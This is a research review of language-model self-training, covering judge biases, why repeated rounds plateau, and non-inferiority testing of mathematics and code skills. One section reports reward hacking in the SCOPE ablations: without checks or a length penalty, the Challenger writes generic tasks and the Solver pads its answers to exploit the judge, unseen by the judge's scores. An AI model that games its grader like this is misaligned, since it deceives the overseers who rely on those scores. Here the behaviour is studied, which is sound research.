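|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric written without the document | GPT-4o-mini's rubrics and grades | 0.33 | 82 |
| Rubric written with the document | GPT-4o-mini's rubrics and grades | 0.34 | 85 |
| Comparisons with a middle-length answer | GPT-4o-mini's rubrics and grades | 0.44 | 84 |
| Rubric written without a document, HealthBench questions | Physicians' rubrics, GPT-4o-mini's grades | 0.27 | 79 |

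The percentages count ties as correct, so the share of pairs in which GPT-4o-mini actually preferred the same answer may be lower.

A correlation of 0.34 is weak, but 85 percent of the pairs were in the right order. These can both be true because POP pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. A moderate error can easily reverse two answers of similar quality, but only a large one can reverse two that are far apart. Suppose that the judge's scores and the true quality of the answers follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.34. The judge would then order about 61 percent of randomly chosen pairs correctly. With about 11 valid answers per question, as in this dataset, the highest and lowest scores are typically more than three standard deviations apart, and the judge would order about 79 percent of such pairs correctly.

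POP's DPO training therefore avoids most of the unreliable middle of the ranking. SCOPE is more exposed to this kind of error because GRPO learns from every score.

Qwen's scores also overstated the differences between the paired answers. On the scale from 0 to 2, Qwen gave the preferred answers an average of 1.79 and the rejected ones 0.51. GPT-4o-mini gave them 1.04 and 0.63, a gap about a third as large.

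The 85 percent is the rate at which Qwen and GPT-4o-mini agree, and GPT-4o-mini is a questionable standard, so the true accuracy could be higher or lower. GPT-4o-mini's rankings depend on the rubric. When it selected pairs using Qwen's rubrics, 7 percent of them were in the wrong order according to its own rubrics. It may also share some of Qwen's biases, in which case the comparison would count their shared mistakes as correct. Training on GPT-4o-mini's labels worked no better than training on Qwen's own, so either the wrong labels did little harm or GPT-4o-mini wasn't a much better judge.

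The paper also includes a "human study", although no person in it rated an answer. GPT-4o-mini graded Qwen's answers to 4,096 HealthBench questions against the physicians' rubrics. This is a better test of the criteria, since physicians chose them, but it still relies on GPT-4o-mini to apply them. Agreement was lower, at 79 percent. Qwen had no document to work from here, and the researchers suspect that a relevant one would have helped.

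Some of the wrong labels came from bad rubrics. GPT-4.1-mini checked 453 of Qwen's criteria and rated 85 percent as faultless, 7 percent as unclear and 3 percent as contradicting the document. Grading also added errors. Agreement rose to 90 percent when Qwen's rubrics were replaced with GPT-4o-mini's, and to 93 percent when Qwen's grades were replaced instead. Some increase was inevitable, since GPT-4o-mini was then partly being compared with itself.

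If the wrong labels were random, they would largely cancel out over a large dataset. Errors that have something in common do more harm.

### Length, generous scores and machine prose

Favoring longer answers is the most familiar of these shared errors. Kwan and colleagues write that rubric judges tend to give longer outputs higher scores, so dividing the grade into separate criteria doesn't remove the bias. A longer answer has more chances to mention what the judge is checking for. The order of the answers can also matter, though less in this evidence. When Song and colleagues had models compare their own answers two at a time, the models chose the first answer 56 percent of the time on average.

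Models also grade their own work leniently. Song and colleagues had several models score their own answers to mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10, and 10 was the most common score for every model. In POP, Qwen and GPT-4o-mini graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Qwen scored 56 percent of the answers higher than GPT-4o-mini did and 23 percent lower.

These results don't prove that a judge prefers its own style, because a lenient judge would give high scores to anybody's answers. To test for that preference, a study would need to compare the judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for equally good answers by others. Leniency alone does limited damage to preference pairs because it raises both answers' scores, though it makes ties more common. A preference for familiar style could matter even when one model writes all the answers, because the judge might choose a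 typical answer over a better but unusual one.

Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes more direct evidence that judges prefer machine prose, from an experiment Meta published on a research blog in September 2026. Meta's researchers removed a section, such as the abstract or introduction, from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement. A model judge then compared the replacement with the original. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and as judge. The judges preferred the machine version in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

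Length and order don't explain this result, because the replacements had to be within about 15 percent of the original's length and the judges saw each pair in both orders. Rubrics made the preference stronger, and when GPT-5.6 wrote grading criteria for each section, the machine version scored higher every time. According to Meta, the rubrics rewarded breadth and fluent prose, and penalized human authors for leaving things out on purpose.

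The judges were wrong only if the published sections really were better, which Meta assumed. Novaknown counts only 38 human judgments in the study, and these compared a model before and after Meta's training instead of testing that assumption. In 18 of them, the researchers judged sections written for their own papers and preferred the trained model 16 times. In the other 20, readers compared stories and preferred the trained model 19 times.

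For that training, Meta first revised the instructions for writing rubrics until expert passages scored higher than machine-written ones. On five validation papers, human scores went from an average of 4.2 below machine scores to 2.76 above them over seven revisions. This correction depends on expert writing, so a model training only on its own text couldn't make it.

### Why repeated rounds stop helping

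POP ran its cycle only once. Studies with several rounds usually find that the first helps most. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained each of four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on the grade-school mathematics answers it had judged correct. The generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four sizes. For the two smallest models, part of the first round's gain came from learning to put the answer in the required format.

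*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares self-made labels with true ones on logic puzzles. In each puzzle, every person either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver has to work out who is who. Each puzzle has exactly one solution. Gemma 3 4B labeled its own answers to puzzles about two or three people, was trained on the labeled answers with DPO, and was then tested on puzzles about up to eight people.

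| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0 |
| One round with its own labels | 40.7 |
| Two rounds with its own labels | 43.3 |
| Three rounds with its own labels | 44.1 |
| One round with true labels | 46.6 |
| One round with its own labels, then one with true labels | 53.2 |

After the first round, another round on the same kind of puzzle added 12.5 points with true labels but only 2.6 with the model's own labels. This suggests that the model's labels limited its improvement more than its ability to learn did.

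The reported results with self-made labels also come from the best of several settings. The model judged each answer many times, and the researchers varied how consistent its judgments had to be before they used the label. In the third round, one setting raised accuracy to 44.1 percent and the other three lowered it. Identifying the best setting requires an answer key, which open-ended tasks don't have.

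Larger models can do better. Gemma 3 12B criticized and revised its answers, then trained on pairs in which it judged the original wrong and the revision right. Its accuracy rose from 47.5 to 52.8 percent, close to the 53.6 percent it reached with true labels. The gains from self-made labels were much smaller on a broader set of reasoning prompts, including some without checkable answers. Qi and colleagues suggest that the judge couldn't reliably tell a plausible but flawed argument from a sound one, though they couldn't separate this from the effect of changing the prompts.

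One reason for the slowdown is that a model's answers become more alike. Song and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. With repeated training, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k. The model was more likely to be right on the first try, but it stopped producing some correct answers that it had occasionally found before. It may have misjudged rare correct answers and rejected them, and so converged on common wrong ones.

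A related problem appears in self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), where the preferred answer always comes from an existing dataset and the rejected one from the current model. *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025) applied SPIN repeatedly to Zephyr-7B. After the first round, the answers from successive versions of the model had almost the same probability distributions. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.7 percent before SPIN to 59.6 after the first round, then fell to 58.6 after the third.

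Yang and colleagues attribute this to a wide gap in probability between the preferred and rejected answers, which they say leaves the model with little to learn. This explanation is incomplete, because the reference model is a copy of the current model at the start of each round, so the loss on every pair is then log 2, however far apart the two answers are. A more important cause may be that the new rejected answers are so similar to the old ones that each round teaches the model much the same thing.

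Many labels were also doubtful. SPIN labeled all of the model's answers as worse than the dataset's, but GPT-4o-mini rated about 30 percent of them as equal or better. One prompt asks for a review of a recently bought item of clothing. The dataset's answer says that the writer can't buy clothes, while Zephyr's describes a blouse it claims to have bought. Yang and colleagues consider Zephyr's answer better, but someone who values honesty might disagree. They also describe the dataset, UltraChat, as human-annotated, although language models generated its conversations.

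Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization uses GPT-4o-mini to score both answers and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred. It also adds a small network that puts random noise into the reference model's predictions for the rejected answer. This network learns to shrink the margin between the two answers while the language model learns to widen it, so the language model always has something to correct. The average benchmark score reached 61.2 percent, compared with about 58.6 percent for SPIN. In separate tests, the noise helped most in the first round and the relabeling in the second. The method continues to improve where SPIN stalls, but it relies on GPT-4o-mini for its labels and on UltraChat for half of its answers.

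### How reward hacking builds up

Stagnation wastes computation, but training can also make a model worse. In reward hacking, training raises the score without raising quality. Kwan and colleagues showed how this happens by removing parts of SCOPE, in which a Challenger writes tasks, a Solver answers them and a frozen Judge grades the answers. Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged 37.7 on their eight open-ended benchmarks.

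| Version of SCOPE | Score after three rounds | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 43.1 | Tasks stayed at a suitable difficulty |
| Challenger frozen after the first round | 40.5 | Tasks became too easy |
| No checks on the tasks | 37.4 | Tasks became generic |
| No length penalty | 32.8 | Answers grew until training collapsed |

The version with a frozen Challenger is an example of stagnation. The Solver's average rubric score on the Challenger's tasks rose from 0.53 to 0.71 over the three rounds, while in the complete version it stayed close to the target of 0.5.

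In the other two versions, different roles hacked the reward. Without the checks, the Challenger drifted toward generic tasks that had little to do with the source article but still produced the middling scores that earn it the most reward. Its reward stayed high while the tasks became more alike and less useful for training.

Without the length penalty, the Solver exploited the Judge's preference for long answers by writing longer ones. Qwen3-8B reasons in a hidden passage before it answers, and the reasoning and the answer must together fit within a fixed number of tokens. Longer answers left less room for reasoning, which became shorter.

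Both versions performed about as well as the complete one through the second round and fell behind only in the third, so an experiment that stopped after two rounds would have missed the problem. The decline showed up on outside benchmarks, graded by a model that took no part in training. The Judge's own scores wouldn't have revealed it, because the Challenger and the Solver had learned to exploit them.

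### A theory of self-rewarding

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation of why repeated self-training can succeed. In their version, the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model. The model therefore prefers whichever answer it was already more likely to write. Each round trains the model on n pairs with a loss similar to DPO's. Their main theorem says that after T rounds, with high probability:

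$$\Pr_x\big[p_T(x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{A+B}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}},\qquad A=c^{-1/2},\qquad B=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here p_T(x) is the probability that the final model gives to its most probable answer to prompt x. If δ is 0.1, the left side is the share of prompts for which this probability is 90 percent or less. The sign ≲ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Three quantities on the right describe the models:

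- κ₀ is large if the starting model is unsure. It is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the starting model's top answer.
- c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence, including the first, gives to its top answer for any prompt.
- γ is the smallest lead, in log-probability, of a top answer over the runner-up.

Term A stays the same from round to round, while term B depends on the starting model and shrinks exponentially as T grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition overcomes a poor start. They also prove that, for some problems, a single round is likely to fail if the starting model spreads its probability over too many answers.

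Suppose n is 10,000 and the starting model's top answer has a probability of 0.01 for every prompt, also the lowest value in the sequence. Then κ₀ is 100 and c is 0.01, so both terms equal 10 after one round. After three rounds, B is 0.9 and the total has fallen from 20 to 10.9. More rounds can't improve the bound much. By definition, κ₀ is never larger than 1/c, so B never exceeds A, and repetition can at most halve the total. A factor of two is no larger than the constants that the theorem leaves out. The result is consistent with early gains followed by a plateau, but it doesn't show that the gains from repetition are large.

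The theorem also assumes that the model class contains the ideal result of each update, and that every prompt has one answer that is clearly more probable than the rest. These assumptions suit short answers better than essays, where changing one word can produce a different answer with almost the same probability. Long answers also make c extremely small. If the most likely token at each step has a probability of at most 0.9, a 400-token answer has a probability of at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. The bound would then be useful only if each round had more than 10¹⁸ pairs. Fu and colleagues work out a more specific version for linear softmax models, which are much simpler than the transformers used in current language models, and leave full transformers to future work.

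Self-Rewarding, POP and SCOPE, the self-training methods for open-ended tasks described so far, use scores from a judge instead of this reward. Those scores can disagree with the model's own probabilities, so the judge can add information that the theorem doesn't cover and biases that it doesn't rule out.

The guarantee's largest limitation is that it concerns the model's confidence, not the quality of its answers. A model that is 99 percent sure of a wrong answer, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, satisfies it. Greater confidence helps when a model's most probable answer is usually right. This fits another result from Qi and colleagues, in which self-training improved accuracy on the first attempt but hardly changed the chance of finding a correct answer in 32 attempts. Greater confidence is less desirable in open-ended work, where a story-writing model that fully met the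 guarantee would write almost the same story every time it got the same prompt.

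## How can an evaluation show that mathematics and code were preserved?

To show that a model kept its skill at mathematics, an evaluation has to rule out a loss large enough to matter. This takes a different statistical test from one that looks for a drop, and usually more questions. Suppose a model scores 80.0 percent on MATH500, trains on its own advice and stories, and then scores 79.2 percent. A paper could correctly report "no significant drop" even though the same data are also consistent with a loss of three percentage points.

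### Why "no significant drop" is a weak claim

The score fell by four questions out of 500, but more answers may have changed, for example 27 from right to wrong and 23 from wrong to right. If training had no overall effect, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the number of losses would behave like the number of heads in 50 coin tosses. Twenty-seven or more heads come up 34 percent of the time, so this result is no evidence of harm. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends this calculation, the exact one-sided McNemar test, for checking whether a modified model has become worse. With 50 changes, though, the test needs at least 32 losses against 18 gains to reach the usual 5 percent level, so it would flag a drop of 2.8 points but not one of 2.4.

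A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the claim that nothing was lost. Before the experiment, the researchers choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept. The model passes if the data rule out any larger loss. The test comes from medicine, where researchers may have to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. The draft of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the difference to lie above the negative of the margin. An equivalence test also sets an upper limit, which a claim of preservation doesn't need because improvement is acceptable.

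*Closing the Social-Semantic Gap* (2026) reports both kinds of test on the same data. An LLM judge scored replies to users' original prompts and to shortened versions of them. The averages were 13.84 and 13.50 out of 15, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.21). The shortened prompts also passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of one point (p = 0.010), but they would have failed with a margin of half a point.

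Because the margin can decide the result, researchers have to set it before they see the scores. The European Medicines Agency's earlier guideline also calls for justifying the margin on clinical as well as statistical grounds. For a language model, the equivalent would be an argument about how much mathematical ability its users would give up for better advice. Setting a margin in advance is rare in machine learning. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, whose weights take up less memory, performs as well as the original, and found none with a margin set in advance.

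### What 500 questions can rule out

Each question contributes −1 to the comparison if the model loses it, +1 if the model gains it, and 0 if nothing changes. When losses and gains are equally likely, the variance of this number is simply p, the share of questions that change. As Kübler and colleagues show, the standard error of the difference over N questions is then:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{p/N}$$

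If results change on 10 percent of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.10 ÷ 500), or about 1.4 points. The one-sided 95 percent limit lies 1.645 standard errors below the observed difference. Even if the two scores were identical, a loss of up to 2.3 points would still be consistent with the data. In the example above, where the score fell by 0.8 points, the limit is a loss of 3.1 points.

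The calculation needs both models' results on every question. If a team had only the two overall scores and treated them as independent, the standard error at 80 percent accuracy would be 2.5 points instead of 1.4.

The table applies the formula to common benchmarks. It assumes that 10 percent of questions change and that the overall score stays the same.

| Benchmark | Questions | Value of one question (points) | Loss that can't be excluded (points) |
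|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.08 | 1.4 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| MBPP | 500 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| AIME, three years | 90 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 | 9.5 |

The AIME figures are rough, because 10 percent of 30 problems is only three. But each problem is worth 3.3 points, so missing one by chance would lower the score by more than a two-point margin allows.

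The 10 percent is also an assumption, and the true rate depends on the models and the benchmark. Among the compressed models that Singh examined, the median rate was 7.7 percent on GSM8K and 14.1 percent on MATH, the collection from which MATH500 comes. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that, when two models each answer once, the variance of the difference is about the accuracy times one minus the accuracy. At 80 percent accuracy, the variance is 0.16, and the limit for MATH500 would be 2.9 points.

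The formula can also be turned round to plan an evaluation. For a margin m, a model whose skill really is unchanged has an 80 percent chance of passing if the number of questions is:

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\, p}{m^2}$$

With p at 10 percent and a margin of two points, the formula gives about 1,550 questions. A one-point margin requires four times as many. A two-point margin also requires four times as many if the model has really lost one point, because the true loss is then only one point short of the margin. Singh uses the same formula for equivalence and gives the chance of passing as 80 percent. That figure is correct for non-inferiority, but the chance is only about 60 percent for the two-sided equivalence test.

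Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, tested five standard sample-size calculators and found that three report the number for unpaired samples in a form that is easy to misuse. Applying the usual correction for pairing to that number gives half the right answer, in one example 515 questions instead of 1,028. Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. When Kotawala allowed for similarities within each subject instead of treating all questions as independent, the number of neighboring pairs on one leaderboard that were too close to separate reliably rose from four to six out of nine.

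### Repeated answers and repeated training runs

A model that samples its answers may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang calls this variation prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging the scores of K answers to each question divides the variance from prediction noise by K but does not reduce data noise.

Sampling several attempts at each problem can greatly reduce prediction noise. If a model solved every problem in a 30-problem AIME set half the time, its score from one attempt at each would have a standard error of 9.1 points from this noise. With 32 attempts at each, the error would be 1.6 points. More attempts don't reduce the error that comes from having only 30 problems, however. If training raises the success rate on some problems and lowers it on others, and these changes have a standard deviation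 of 15 points, the average change has a standard error of 2.7 points however many attempts are sampled.

Wang estimates that on HumanEval, two models with about 50 percent accuracy must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable if each answers every question once and their results are not paired by question. Either pairing the results or averaging several answers per question reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Those two figures imply that adding more answers could not lower it below about 6.6 points.

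Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the noise completely. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same command, 1.3 percent of the answers switched between right and wrong because of rounding errors. Using different hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8 percent.

*Shorthand for Thought* (2026) combines pairing with repetition to test whether fine-tuning a model to write its reasoning in a compressed form changes its accuracy. The evaluation runs each model five times, averages the five results for each question, and subtracts one model's average from the other's. It then uses a t-test on these differences to check whether the 90 percent interval lies within two points of zero. For non-inferiority, only the lower end of that interval matters.

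All of these measurements describe one trained model, and a second training run with the same data in a different order produces a different model. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice with the same prompts and reward model. One run scored 80.6 percent on MATH500 and 45.0 percent on GPQA-Diamond, and the other scored 78.6 and 49.0. Measuring this variation requires more training runs. Sampling more answers from the same model can't average it out, because a change of training seed can shift scores on many questions in the same direction.

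Confidence intervals are wide when there are only a few runs. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares two training methods with three seeds each. The gains were 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the average gain runs from 1.64 to 4.65. Three seeds were enough to show some gain because the gains were large compared with their spread. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports smaller differences on GSM8K and MBPP, and notes that its three runs per setting can't establish statistical significance.

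Showing that a loss is small is harder still. If the change in score averages zero across runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, three runs can rule out losses above 2.5 points and five can rule out losses above 1.4. These limits treat the benchmark's questions as fixed, and including the error from the choice of questions would raise them.

### What to compare the trained model with

The most important comparison is between the model before and after this round of training, using the same evaluation code. A published score for the starting model is a poor substitute because a different prompt or answer parser can change the score by more than training plausibly could.

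A loss relative to the starting model can have several causes. SFT on the same prompts, using the preferred answers, helps to separate them. If SFT and DPO both lower the MATH500 score by three points, the prompts or the answers are more likely the cause. If only DPO lowers it, the cause is more likely the preference step. A second control applies the same preference method to human-written prompts. Without it, an experiment can show that a recipe is harmless but not whether synthetic prompts are better or worse than human ones.

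These comparisons need equal numbers of training steps, because more steps give a model more opportunity to drift. Yin, Fu and colleagues trained on sets of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 chat prompts for 15 passes each, so the larger sets also got more rounds of training (15, 30 and 60 respectively). As they acknowledge, this doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training.

Their main experiments are better controlled. Every reinforcement-learning run uses the same algorithm, with 5,000 prompts and 60 rounds, and only the prompt source and the reward differ. The SFT controls are weaker because one is trained on solutions to mathematics problems and the other on conversations from UltraChat, so a difference between SFT and reinforcement learning could come from the data as well as the method.

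As a further control, a team could run its benchmarks on a slightly damaged copy of the model to check that they can detect a small loss. A placebo group plays a similar role in a clinical trial by showing that the trial can detect a difference when there is one. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial without this ability makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which makes a false finding of non-inferiority more likely. When Kübler and colleagues stored the weights of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct in 4 bits each, accuracy over 25,282 questions fell by 1.7 points, and their tests detected the loss. If a team's benchmarks can't distinguish such a copy from the original, they probably can't detect a similar loss from training either.

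### Answer format and token limits

A model can reason correctly and still get no credit because the grading program can't find its answer. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false theorems and then tested it on ordinary mathematics. The starting model scored 0.13 on MATH-500, largely because it ignored the template for the final answer. It scored 0.55 after SFT and 0.65 after reinforcement learning.

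GSM8K better measures how much the reasoning improved, because the starting model already formatted its answers correctly there. The model scored 0.83 before training, 0.82 after SFT and 0.88 after reinforcement learning. Most of the apparent gain from SFT on MATH-500 may therefore have come from better formatting.

Scores on code and mathematics can depend on how a model's output is processed before it is graded. Yin, Fu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B-Base often wrote the characters for a line break instead of an actual line break, which made its programs invalid. Converting these characters to line breaks raised its MBPP score from 9.8 to 43.1 percent. In a test by Singh, a different rule for extracting answers raised one model's GSM8K score from 23.2 to 56.6 percent on the same output.

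Formatting errors can hide a real loss of reasoning ability. If a starting model loses ten points to bad formatting, and training fixes the formatting but makes the model lose five points through worse reasoning, its score still rises by five. Conversely, a model trained on conversation may stop putting its final answer in a box, which lowers its score even if its reasoning is no worse.

To tell the two apart, a team can sort the wrong answers into format errors and reasoning errors, as Yin, Fu and colleagues did for MATH500. They had a separate language model label every wrong answer, but it labeled almost every response without an extractable answer a format error, even if the response just repeated itself. They therefore kept the format-error label only when the correct answer appeared near the end of the response or matched the extracted answer once units were removed. They then read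 the remaining format errors in the main comparison themselves, which matters because a short answer such as "2" can appear near the end of a response by coincidence.

Token limits cause a similar confusion. Zouak and colleagues also asked their models whether 347 true theorems were true. When asked directly, the starting model recognized only 36 percent of them. It called very few false, but on 62 percent it ran out of tokens before giving a verdict. Preference training often changes the length of answers, so under a fixed limit, scores can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with skill. Evaluators can show how much of the change comes from length by reporting the share of answers cut off and rerunning those questions with a higher limit.

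### Contaminated and saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Synthetic prompts are especially risky because the model that writes them may have been trained on the benchmark and can reproduce its problems in new words, which a search for matching text would miss. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 on worked solutions to murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Olmo 3's score rose from 66 percent to 82–87 percent when the training data used exact copies of the mysteries, and to 81–87 percent when it used reworded ones. The solutions came from stronger models, so some of the gain may come from better reasoning rather than familiarity with the mysteries.

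Even new test questions can favor the fine-tuned model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) translated GSM8K into Greek with a model from the same family as the one that generated the training data. The starting model scored about five points lower on these translations than on a set translated by people, while all three fine-tuned models scored slightly higher. With the machine translations included, one fine-tuned model scored 0.6 points above the starting model, but on the human translations alone it scored 1.1 points below. The fine-tuned models had learned the translating model's style. A team that uses a model to write new test problems should therefore include some written by people.

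A benchmark can miss a loss of ability if its questions are too easy or too hard. A slightly weakened model will still answer easy questions. At the other extreme, Qwen3-4B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems in tests by Zouak and colleagues, so training could not have lowered its score. The informative questions are those that a model sometimes gets right. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and got the same result every time on 5,604 of them. Dropping those questions nearly halved the work of testing compressed versions of the model and kept most of the questions on which the compressed versions differed from the original.

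### Checkpoints and averages

Developers usually save several versions of a model during training and may report the best. In one run by Yin, Fu and colleagues, which trained on science and other questions with checkable answers, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 53.5 percent after five passes through the data and 38.9 percent after 15. The starting model scored 43.4 percent, so the same run could appear to show a gain of ten points or a loss of more than four, depending on the version reported. Even if four versions are equally good, picking the one with the highest score adds about 1.5 points on average when their scores have independent errors of 1.4 points. Developers can avoid this by fixing the final step in advance or by choosing a version on separate validation questions.

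Average scores can also hide losses. Among 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, Singh found 145 with identical scores, but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right. Identical scores are therefore poor evidence of identical behavior, though these differences don't show that the compressed models were worse.

An average over several benchmarks can also hide a loss on one of them. Kübler and colleagues therefore use both a pooled test, which combines all the questions, and a test based on the benchmark with the strongest sign of a drop. For one 8-bit version of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, the pooled test showed no significant drop (p = 0.21), while the other test gave p = 0.014. For a non-inferiority claim, the safest rule is to require a pass on both mathematics and code, but this makes an undamaged model more likely to fail. If it has an 80 percent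 chance of passing each and the two results are independent, it passes both only 64 percent of the time.

### Counting the problems a model can still solve

Average accuracy can stay the same while a model becomes unable to solve some problems. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time before training, and afterward always solves the first and never solves the second. Its average accuracy is 50 percent before and after. But given eight attempts at each problem, it would almost always have solved both before training, and now it solves only one.

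The measure that reveals this is pass@k, which Song and colleagues used in their study of repeated self-training. If a model writes n answers to a problem and c of them are correct, the standard estimate is:

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@k is one minus the chance that k answers drawn from the n sampled for a problem are all wrong. With 4 correct answers out of 32, pass@1 is 12.5 percent and pass@8 is about 70 percent. For a stable estimate, n should be well above k. When n equals k, a single lucky answer raises a problem's score from 0 to 100 percent.

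A fall in pass@k for large k is convincing only if the benchmark has enough problems. On AIME 2026, Yin, Fu and colleagues measured a pass@32 of 36.7 percent for Qwen3-4B-Base and 26.7 percent for the version trained on chat prompts, a difference of three problems. Over three years of AIME, the trained version scored higher, at 36.7 percent compared with 33.3 percent for the base model.

### Confirming the gain on open-ended tasks

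A claim that training preserved mathematics also needs evidence that the model improved at something else, because a training run that changed nothing would preserve mathematics too. The judge used to measure that improvement should not have been used in training. Even then, the size of the gain can depend on the judge. When Yin, Fu and colleagues replaced Qwen2-72B-Instruct with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, their chat-trained model's lead on AlpacaEval 2 over two models trained with verifiers fell from 26–31 points to 10–13 points, though the order of the three models stayed the same.

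The win rate should also be length-controlled. Arena-Hard has a version that corrects for both length and formatting, such as headings and bullet points.

Evaluators can then use a modest number of human ratings to check whether people agree with the judge. If raters who don't know which model is which prefer the trained model in 60 percent of 200 comparisons, the 95 percent interval runs from about 53 to 67 percent. With 50 comparisons it would run from about 46 to 74 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected from a tie.

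### A protocol for a small team

This plan is for a model with 4 to 8 billion parameters that answers without a long reasoning phase. In the experiments by Yin, Fu and colleagues, trained models of this size scored roughly 40 to 80 percent on MATH500, OlympiadBench (675 competition problems), Minerva Math (272 quantitative problems) and MBPP, so in 2026 these benchmarks could still show both gains and losses. Scores were closer to the maximum on HumanEval, at 78 to 90 percent, and closer to zero on AIME, at 11 to 16 percent. Larger models, and models that reason at length, need harder tests.

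1. **Set the rules before training.** Write down the final training step, the benchmarks and the margins. Two points for mathematics and three for code are realistic. MATH500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math and three years of AIME give 1,537 mathematics questions, and MBPP and HumanEval give 664 coding problems. If 10 percent of results change, each set gives an undamaged model a chance of about 80 percent of passing. If 20 percent change, the chance for mathematics falls to about 54 percent.
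2. **Train the controls.** Starting from the same checkpoint, run the preference method on synthetic prompts, the same method on human prompts, and SFT on the preferred answers to the synthetic prompts, all for the same number of steps. Use five seeds for the main method and three for each control. At the 20 to 27 GPU-hours per run that Yin, Fu and colleagues report, these 11 runs would take 220 to 300 GPU-hours.
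3. **Evaluate every model in the same way.** Use one prompt template, temperature, token limit and answer parser, with eight answers per question and 32 for AIME. Include the starting model and a 4-bit copy of it. Save every answer so that other people can repeat the analysis.
4. **Look for false changes.** Report how many answers were cut off or unreadable, and sort a sample of the wrong ones into format and reasoning errors. Use GSM8K as an additional check on format. Search the synthetic prompts for reworded test questions, and add some recent problems written by people.
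5. **Test for non-inferiority.** For each question, subtract the starting model's average from the trained model's, and calculate the one-sided 95 percent limit separately for mathematics and code. Then calculate a second limit from the variation between seeds. Call a skill preserved only if both limits are above the negative of the margin. This is a simple rule, and a joint analysis of the two sources of error would be stricter. If a limit falls below the margin but the drop isn't significant, the result is inconclusive.
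6. **Look beneath the average.** Report each benchmark separately, the number of questions lost and gained, and pass@k for k up to 8 on AIME.
7. **Confirm the open-ended gain.** Use a judge from outside the training process with length control, and collect at least 200 blind human comparisons between the trained model and the starting one.

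## Do mathematics and code scores hold after training on self-generated open-ended data?

Mathematics scores mostly hold. Instruction-tuned models trained on their own open-ended data usually finished within about a point of their starting scores, although two studies found losses of two to three points on grade-school problems. There is almost no evidence on code, because the main studies never ran any code their models wrote.

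### POP's mathematics scores

Huang and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-2.5-7B separately on health, creative writing and general instructions, producing six models. They tested all six on ten benchmarks that the training hadn't targeted. Four of these test mathematics, one is GPQA-Diamond, and the other five test factual and medical knowledge. The prompts contained no worked examples. The models answered each GSM8K and MATH500 problem four times and each AIME problem 64 times, and the scores are averages.

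| Model and training data | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before POP | 78.8 | 61.2 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Health | 80.0 | 64.0 | 7.8 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 80.2 | 62.3 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| General instructions | 83.3 | 64.3 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Instruction-tuned model, before POP | 90.6 | 75.6 | 12.4 | 8.1 |
| Health | 90.5 | 75.8 | 12.0 | 8.2 |
| Creative writing | 90.2 | 74.8 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
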